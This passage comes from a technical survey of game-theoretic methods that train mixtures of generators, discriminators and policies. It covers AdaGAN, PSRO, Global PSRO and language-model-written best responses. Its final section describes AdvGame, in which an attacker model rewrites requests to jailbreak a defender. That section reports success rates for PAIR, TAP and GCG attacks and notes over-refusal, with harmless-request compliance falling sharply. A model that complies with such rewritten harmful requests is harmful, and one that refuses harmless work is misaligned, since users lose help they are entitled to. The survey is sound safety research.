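If the mixture currently has distribution q, the best distribution for the new generator is

r(x) = max(0, λp(x) − (1 − β)q(x))/β,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The discriminator supplies the ratio of q to p, which equals (1 − D)/D when D is optimal.

For example, suppose the data have four equally common modes and the first generator covers only one. With β = 1/2, λ is 2/3, and the formula assigns the new generator probability 1/3 on each missing mode. The mixture then has probability 1/2 on the first mode and 1/6 on each of the others. In the next round, λ is 1, the new generator again covers only those three modes, and the mixture matches the data exactly.

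The fourth step resembles fictitious play, especially with β = 1/t in round t, but the new generator is not a best response to the discriminator. A best response would collapse to a single point. AdaGAN instead adds a whole distribution, which avoids this collapse but requires a stronger oracle.

If every new generator matches its target exactly, each round multiplies the divergence from the data by at most 1 − β. With β = 0.3, ten rounds reduce the divergence to less than 3% of its original value. The process finishes in finitely many rounds if and only if the first generator's density is at most some fixed multiple of the data's density everywhere. Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that the fast rate is less surprising than it looks, because the target depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows.

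Tolstikhin and colleagues prove that adding an imperfect generator still improves the mixture under either of two weak-learning conditions. The first requires the new generator to be closer to its target than the mixture is to the data. However, β must exceed the share of the data that the mixture misses completely, and the target differs slightly from r. The second uses r itself and covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the new generator's divergence from its target must be less than β/4 times the mixture's divergence from the data, which is one-fortieth when β = 0.1. Tolstikhin and colleagues concede that this may be too strong to call weak learning, and a GAN that misses modes may well fail to meet it.

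They tested the method on clusters of points in the plane. For ten clusters, the table shows the median share, over 35 runs, of the real data that lies in the region covered by the generated data. A single GAN covered 0.59.

| Method | 3 GANs | 10 GANs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best one | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mix independent GANs equally | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Train each on the half of the data that the last discriminator rated most clearly real | 0.86 | 1.00 |
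| AdaGAN, β = 1/t | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Training each new generator on what earlier ones missed clearly beat mixing independently trained generators. The exact reweighting formula mattered less here, since the crude rule in the third row did equally well. On images of handwritten digits, the reweighting picked out particular styles, such as thin strokes, but Tolstikhin and colleagues found no suitable way to measure whether diversity had improved.

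### Training against past opponents

*An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) proves a convergence rate for a method called Chekhov GAN. In each round, the generator player chooses the generator with the lowest total payoff against all past discriminators. The discriminator player follows the gradients of the past payoffs, with a penalty that keeps the weights from changing quickly. After T rounds, each player's strategy is an equal mixture of all its past networks, and the duality gap is of order 1/√T.

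The generator player uses follow the leader, which can have high regret against an arbitrary opponent but works here because the discriminator changes slowly. Suppose the game lasts T rounds, d is the largest distance between two settings of the discriminator's weights, and L is the maximum rate at which the payoff changes with those weights. The weights move by at most d/√(2T) per round, so the payoff of any generator changes by at most Ld/√(2T). The regret of follow the leader is at most the sum of these changes plus a constant, or about Ld√(T/2). The discriminator player's regret is at most Ld√(2T). For Ld = 1, and ignoring the constant, these bounds together guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 after about 1,800 rounds.

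This proof assumes that the payoff is concave in the discriminator's weights and that the generator player can find the exact minimum over all generators, however complicated the network. Grnarova and colleagues show that concavity holds for a single-layer discriminator, but it fails for deep ones. Without concavity, Hazan and Koren's lower bound rules out an efficient general method, even with exact best responses.

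The practical version meets neither assumption. It uses deep networks, takes gradient steps, and keeps only a few past networks. It also generates images from the newest generator alone, so its output is not the mixture the theorem covers.

Training against past opponents still seems to help. In one test, each image combined three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. An ordinary GAN produced an average of 629 of these combinations in 25,600 generated images. Training against five past networks raised the average to 743, and ten raised it to 795. The standard deviation between runs fell from 121 to 37. The results were less clear in a test on photographs of faces, where the average number of real images that the generator seemed to miss fell from about 3,000 to 1,400, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

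In Fictitious GAN, Ge and colleagues train each new network against an equal mixture of all its past opponents, as in fictitious play. In the example with 0s and 1s, the generator still produces only 0s or only 1s in each round, but the average share of 1s converges to 0.25.

Ge and colleagues prove that the average of the generated distributions converges to the data distribution and that the newest discriminator converges to 1/2 everywhere, but they give no rate. The proof assumes exact best responses from networks that can represent any distribution or function. It also relies on John Danskin's 1954 theorem for continuous payoffs, although log(1 − D) falls to minus infinity where the discriminator assigns a point probability 1 of being real. In practice, the method keeps five past generators and five past discriminators and takes a few gradient steps per round.

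The measured benefit of Fictitious GAN is doubtful. On CIFAR-10 without labels, it had an Inception score of 6.63, compared with a published 6.16 for the ordinary GAN, but the ordinary GAN scored 6.72 when Ge and colleagues trained it themselves. With labels, the score rose from 7.16 to 7.27, a gain about the size of each score's reported standard deviation.

*A New Paradigm for Generative Adversarial Networks Based on Randomized Decision Rules* (Kim, Song and Liang, 2023) keeps a probability distribution over all possible generator weights instead of a list of generators. The method uses one discriminator and draws generators with a Markov chain, a random walk through the space of weights that favours generators that do well against the discriminator. At equilibrium the discriminator is fixed and the generator is random. The convergence proof relies on the random walk sampling the distribution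 properly, which is hard to check for a large network.

### A table of networks

*GANGs* (Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory of finite games directly to GANs. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a network has only finitely many possible settings (up to about 10⁹⁶³³ for 1,000 weights of 32 bits each). Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies without any condition on the shape of the payoff.

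Using mixtures also avoids the local equilibria at which gradient training can stop, where only a large change of weights would help a player. A player using a mixture can always gain by giving a little probability to a better network, however different its weights are, so every local equilibrium of the mixed game is also a global one.

Each player still has to search for a better network. Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded best response as the best strategy that a player's search can return. In a resource-bounded equilibrium, one more search by each player finds no improvement. They look for this equilibrium with Parallel Nash Memory, a version of double oracle that accepts resource-bounded best responses. If every search comes within ε of the best response, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy once the algorithm stops, but a poorer search can make it stop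 too early.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested their method on clusters of points in the plane, where missing modes are easy to see. With the plain algorithm, the discriminator rated narrow beams of the empty space around the data as real. The generator moved its samples into one of these beams, and the discriminator's next response then rated other beams as real. They solved this by scattering extra fake points evenly over the whole area. The mixtures then reached every cluster in all but one of the test cases, while an ordinary GAN often missed some.

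The generators still covered only part of each cluster, because a generator's best response is to produce a single point. Slowing the generator's learning spread the samples out more but put some of them outside the clusters. A more accurate oracle can therefore make each generator worse at representing the data, even though the theory requires accurate oracles. A mixture of single points can in principle converge to any distribution, but it would need far too many networks.

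In *DO-GAN*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2021) apply double oracle to larger image models. They estimate the payoff table from a few batches of data and stop when neither new network improves its player's payoff by more than a chosen tolerance.

Since the networks would soon fill the memory, one version deletes those with the lowest probability once a list is too long. Another stores the knowledge of several networks in a single one. Double oracle's convergence guarantee covers neither the deletions nor the inexact responses. In one comparison, the version with deletions improved a stacked GAN's Fréchet inception distance from 6.98 to 6.32. (This distance compares statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better.)

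Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork (2020) avoid the search problem in *Private Post-GAN Boosting* by starting after training has finished. One player chooses among samples from generators saved during training, and the other chooses among saved discriminators. Multiplicative weights lowers the probability of samples that the chosen discriminator classifies as fake. Both lists are finite, and the best discriminator can be found by trying them all, so Freund and Schapire's theorem applies. With 100,000 samples, reaching a gap of 0.05 takes about 2,300 rounds and doesn't require training any more networks.

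Their main purpose is to produce synthetic data without revealing too much about any person in the original data. The method therefore adds noise to the choice of discriminator, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. As with any fixed set of strategies, the quality of the equilibrium depends on which generators and discriminators are in the lists. Reweighting can make a rare mode more common only if at least one saved generator produced it.

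### One network in place of a mixture

A single generator can approximate a mixture if it is large enough. Arora and colleagues combine T generators into one network with an extra noise input, whose range they divide into T intervals of equal probability, one for each generator. A small selector circuit detects which interval the input falls in and switches off the other generators by adding a large negative number before their final layer, which turns negative values into zeros. Except near the boundaries between intervals, the network outputs a sample from one generator chosen at random.

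The combined network forms an approximate pure equilibrium with a discriminator that always returns 1/2. Its size is of order p² log(p/ε)/ε², which is about p times the size of each generator in the mixture, leaving aside the factor log(p/ε)/ε². This is a large increase, but the argument shows that randomising over networks is not essential when the network already has random input.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, where they prove an approximate minimax theorem for a broad class of games between neural networks. In these games, the payoff is concave or convex in the functions or distributions that the networks represent, though it may have no useful structure in the weights. A larger network can approximate an average of smaller ones, so a single pair of networks can come close to the mixed equilibrium.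 Gidel and colleagues therefore see less reason to keep explicit mixtures.

This weakens the case for mixtures based on what networks can represent, but it does not settle how to train the networks. The three-point generator on the circle could represent the data exactly, yet it never converged under best responses. MIX+GAN also outperformed a single network of the same size, which suggests that a mixture can be easier to train, though that comparison covers only one kind of GAN.

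### Stable training without a mixture

Changing the payoff can also prevent cycling. In the game with payoff xy, x determines how steeply the discriminator's score changes. Suppose a penalty of μx²/2 for steepness is subtracted from the discriminator's payoff, which adds curvature that a plain matrix game lacks. The discriminator's step then takes x to x + h(y − μx), while the generator's step stays the same. For μ between h and 2, play spirals inwards, and each step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − hμ + h² on average. With h = 0.01 and μ = 1, the distance halves roughly every 140 steps.

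In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) apply penalties of this kind to the discriminator's steepness at both real and generated images, and use a payoff that compares each generated image with a real one. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Their simplified network, trained without a mixture or a list of past opponents, did better than StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN, on several image datasets and compared well with some diffusion models.

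Diffusion models largely replaced GANs for general image generation in the early 2020s. They learn to remove noise from images by minimising an ordinary prediction error, so their training has no opponent and does not cycle. They are slower, though, because they usually need many passes through a network to produce an image, while a GAN needs one. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by using a discriminator to train a diffusion model to produce images in one to four steps.

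## Trained policies as approximate best responses

DO-GAN estimates its payoff table from samples and adds networks that are only roughly best responses. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, do the same in games that unfold over many moves. A pure strategy here is a policy, usually a neural network, that picks each action from what the player has seen so far. A round of PSRO, as Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) describe it in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, has four steps:

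1. Play the listed policies against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Give the table to a solver, which returns a mixture for each player.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards, against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the lists.

In step 3 the opponent's mixture stays fixed, so the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment. If both players learned at the same time, each would face an opponent whose strategy kept changing. The solver in step 2 determines which older algorithm PSRO approximates. PSRO approximates double oracle if the solver returns the equilibrium of the table, and fictitious play if the solver gives all past responses equal weight.

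In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) credit PSRO and its variants with leading results in StarCraft in 2019 and in Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game, in 2020. Both games are far too large to compute exact best responses.

### What the approximations lose

A trained policy that beats the current mixture reveals a weakness in it. When training produces no such policy, there may be none, or the learner may have failed to find it, so this failure does not prove that PSRO has finished. As Bighashdel and colleagues note, the duality gap can be computed exactly only in small discrete games. In larger games, researchers estimate it by training more best responses, so a weak learner leads them to underestimate the gap.

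The method of Bighashdel and colleagues shows how a search can miss an improvement. Ordinary PSRO simulates separate training games for each player, while their method records one set of games between the current mixtures and trains every player's response on it. These games contain few examples of situations that the current mixtures avoid, and the best response may depend on those situations. With some exploration added while recording the games, the method came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO and needed far fewer simulated games.

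Errors in the payoff table are easier to control than errors in the best responses. If every entry is within δ of the true payoff, each of the two terms in the duality gap is off by at most δ, so an equilibrium of the estimated table has a gap of at most 2δ in the true restricted game. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each player has 100 policies, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 10,300 games per entry are enough for all 10,000 entries to be within 0.05 of the truth with probability 95%. That is roughly 100 million games in total, though fewer usually suffice because errors partly cancel in a mixture. No comparable calculation exists for how much training it takes to find a best response.

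### Choosing which policy to add

Double oracle can be slow even with exact best responses, as in the bigger-number game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* extends this result to every fixed rule that sets the mixture using only the payoffs between listed strategies. For any such rule and any N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies.

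The proof constructs the game one strategy at a time, based on the mixtures the rule produces. Whenever the rule calls for a new response, the proof adds a strategy that is the best response to the current mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every earlier strategy. Both players should use the last strategy because it beats all the others, but the rule finds it only after finding all the others.

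With better-chosen mixtures, the method would have found the last strategy much sooner, because the game can be built so that this strategy is also the best response to some mixture of the first three. In a hard game whose equilibrium uses S strategies, S + 2 additions can be enough. But choosing the right mixtures requires information about the full game.

Global PSRO looks for useful mixtures by trying several and testing the results. Its measure is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the listed policies can achieve against all opponents in the full game. (Exploitability here is the average of the two players' possible gains, which is half the duality gap.) Anytime double oracle also finds the least exploitable mixture, but it adds a response to that mixture without checking how much the addition helps. A round of Global PSRO works as follows:

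1. Take 16 mixtures of the listed policies, one from the restricted equilibrium and 15 at random.
2. Train a single network to respond to all 16, with the mixture as part of its input. This gives 16 candidate policies.
3. For each candidate, estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding it. A regret-minimising rule adjusts the mixture while a second network learns to beat it.
4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the response that the second network found to the enlarged population.

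A small change in a mixture usually leaves the best response unchanged, so the set of mixtures splits into regions with one best response each. Random mixtures are useful because, when widely scattered, they are likely to fall in several of these regions.

With exact best responses, the expected number of additions in the hard games is at most

2 + 2S/(1 − (1 − c)¹⁵),

where c is the smallest chance that a random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. If S = 1 and c = 0.01, this is about 16, while the slow rule needs 99 additions in a game with 100 strategies. But c depends on the game and can be tiny, in which case the bound is no better than adding everything.

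The largest experiment used 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The table shows the estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs. NeuPL, in the last row, stores all its policies in one network, and Global PSRO does the same with its candidate policies.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
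| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, best final result | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Each training run takes 2.4 million steps, so the columns correspond to 8, 32 and 64 runs. Global PSRO uses two runs and adds two policies per round, so its advantage does not come from adding more policies per run. With half the budget, it was less exploitable than any other method was with the full budget.

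These figures could overstate Global PSRO's performance, because they come from the same kind of trained evaluator that it uses to select policies, and it may favour populations that are hard for such evaluators to beat. The results in three smaller games are more reliable because exact evaluation was possible there. Global PSRO did best in Liar's dice and Leduc poker, and about as well as ordinary PSRO in Kuhn poker. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the selection step matters.

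### Letting a language model redesign the solver

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) keep the usual way of adding policies and search for a better solver. They use AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, starting from the versions that have scored best so far. They score each version by the exploitability after 100 PSRO iterations on four small games. Best responses and payoffs are exact, so any difference in score comes from the solver.

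The search produced a complicated solver that combined several rules and changed their weights over time. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time and tested the results on 14 other games. Most of the complexity turned out to be unnecessary, so they replaced the solver with a much simpler one, which typically lowered exploitability on those games by about another 13%.

The simple solver runs many small steps on the payoff table. In each step, it takes each policy's payoff against the opponent's current mixture, subtracts the unweighted average payoff of all listed policies, and adds the difference to that policy's running total. Policies with positive totals get probabilities in proportion to those totals. For example, totals of 3, 1 and −4 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The solver outputs the average mixture over all steps, and the number of steps grows with the number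 of policies. Ordinary regret matching, an older rule with a convergence guarantee, instead subtracts the payoff of the player's current mixture.

In comparisons with standard solvers, both the complicated and the simple version ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12. Li and colleagues give no convergence guarantee, and the simple rule as they define it can miss the equilibrium of the restricted game. Suppose the equilibrium uses two policies with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and a third policy does worse. At equilibrium the two good policies earn the same amount, which is more than the average of all three, so their totals grow at the same rate and the rule drifts towards using each half the time. This may do little harm in the first 100 iterations if most of the exploitability comes from policies not yet added. The worst-case theorem about restricted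 payoffs also applies to this solver, even if it does well on typical games.

### Best responses written as programs

A language model can also replace reinforcement learning as the oracle. In Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), the model receives the rules of the game and the source code of the opponent's policies, or a summary of it, and writes a program that should beat their mixture. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and compared three ways of writing the program:

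- a single attempt,
- up to ten revisions if the program loses to the mixture,
- an AlphaEvolve search over many versions.

One test was a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. These are the results in points per match:

| Method | Average result | Worst loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, single attempt from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
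| CSRO, revisions from source code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The average mostly reflects how well a method exploits weak opponents. At equilibrium a player throws at random and breaks even with everyone, so a low worst loss is closer to the aim of PSRO. The model needed information about the opponents to keep its worst loss low. When it wrote programs without any, its average was still 135.3, but its worst loss was 614.2.

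Hennes and colleagues measure exploitability by the worst loss to any of the 43 programs, but this is only a lower bound, since none of those programs was designed to beat CSRO. The player draws one program from CSRO's mixture and uses it for the whole match. If the programs in the mixture are predictable, an opponent who has read them could work out within a few throws which one it faces, then win most of the remaining throws.

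The poker test has a similar weakness. In matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 on average to a nearly optimal player, compared with 58.4 for PSRO with reinforcement learning. Of the other two opponents, one called whenever possible and the other folded whenever possible. An equilibrium player is a poor test of exploitability because it does not try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws Rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium mixture but loses every round to a player who always throws Paper.

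Programs have the advantage of being readable. In rock-paper-scissors, the program with the best average used 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw and weighted each one's vote by its recent success. The best poker program estimated how often the opponent folded and used this to decide when to bluff.

### Policies against environments

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, set up a game between a player who chooses a policy and one who chooses an environment, such as a maze or a busy street. The payoff is the policy's success rate. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both as programs, and each round has four steps:

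1. Write several variants of the latest policy and keep the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. Test every stored policy in every stored environment, with 100 episodes for each pair.
3. Find the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over the stored environments.
4. Write several variants of the newest environment and keep the one in which this mixture does worst.

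COvolve chooses each new environment in response to a mixture of policies, but fits each new policy to a single environment. In double oracle, both players respond to mixtures. If the equilibrium mixes two environments, the best response might be a policy that handles both fairly well, but step 1 does not search for one.

The mixture still protects against forgetting. The newest policy often did worse in older environments, and in those cases the mixture kept earlier policies in use. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in a driving simulator, in a town that had not appeared in training. The optimised mixture completed 71% of its drives, the newest policy 62%, and an equal mixture of all policies 13%. These are averages over only two runs, but they show how much weak early policies can lower performance when all policies have the same weight. In three standard mazes, which were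 easier than the training mazes, the optimised mixture and the newest policy both succeeded every time.

The environment player needs restrictions because its best response would otherwise be a maze with no exit. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore make the language model build environments from functions that keep them solvable. These restrictions are part of the game's definition, and the mixture is robust only to environments similar to those the model has written.

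### Attackers and defenders that are both language models

Developers also train language models against attacks. An attacker model rewrites requests so that a defender model will handle them wrongly, and the defender learns to handle them correctly. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called AdvGame to train both models at once. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information.

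The attacker writes two versions of each request, and a judge model checks that they keep the original meaning. The defender answers each valid version twice. The judge then compares answers in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. The attacker and defender both learn from these comparisons, with a penalty for drifting too far from their starting points.

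In AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Both players do badly if the defender produces gibberish, so the game is not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game, in which the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, would make the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win every time by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The defender would then learn little about resisting requests for dangerous help.

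Using a game that is not zero-sum gives up most of the guarantees of zero-sum games. Different equilibria can have different payoffs, so the game need not have a single value, and low regret for both players no longer ensures that their average strategies form an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium mixture also limits the defender's loss against every opponent. At an equilibrium of AdvGame, the attacker cannot do better at its own goal by changing strategy, but an attacker with another goal, such as making the defender useless, might do more damage.

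Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for an idealised version of their game. They argue that the defender can optimise its answer to each prompt separately, regardless of how often the attacker sends it. The best answer is a probability distribution over texts, and the penalty for drifting makes it unique. Once the defender's answers are fixed, the attacker's best strategy is unique for the same reason.

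The derivation assumes that the defender's answer can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If an attacker can turn a harmless and a harmful request into the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. The two problems can then no longer be solved separately, and the proof of uniqueness fails. The derivation also assumes that the answer to each prompt can be chosen independently, but changing a neural network's answer to one prompt usually changes its answers to others.

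The experiments compare AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, a zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. PAIR and TAP search for readable prompts that work on a particular model, while GCG finds usually nonsensical strings of characters.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
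| Fixed set of adversarial prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but slightly worse against GCG. The penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary text, so its defender never trained on attacks like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues leave such attacks to separate filters.

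The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from giving up the zero-sum game, because Self-RedTeam also shares one set of weights between attacker and defender and learns from scores instead of pairwise comparisons. A version of AdvGame that learned from scores had a success rate of 15.0% against PAIR, so learning from pairwise comparisons accounts for part of the difference.

The extra safety made the models comply with fewer harmless requests. On one set of these requests, Qwen's compliance rate fell from 100% to 94.4%, and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

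AdvGame ends with one attacker and one defender. Each is a moving average of the model's weights during training, which stabilises learning but does not produce a mixture of saved models. Paulus and colleagues mention earlier methods that evolve a diverse set of attackers over many rounds. A PSRO-style method could keep such a set and train the defender against a mixture of those attackers.

Paulus and colleagues report attack success rates, not a duality gap. A success rate gives a lower bound on how often the best attack would work. To estimate the gap, they would also have to train a new defender against the final attacker and measure how much it improved on the old one.
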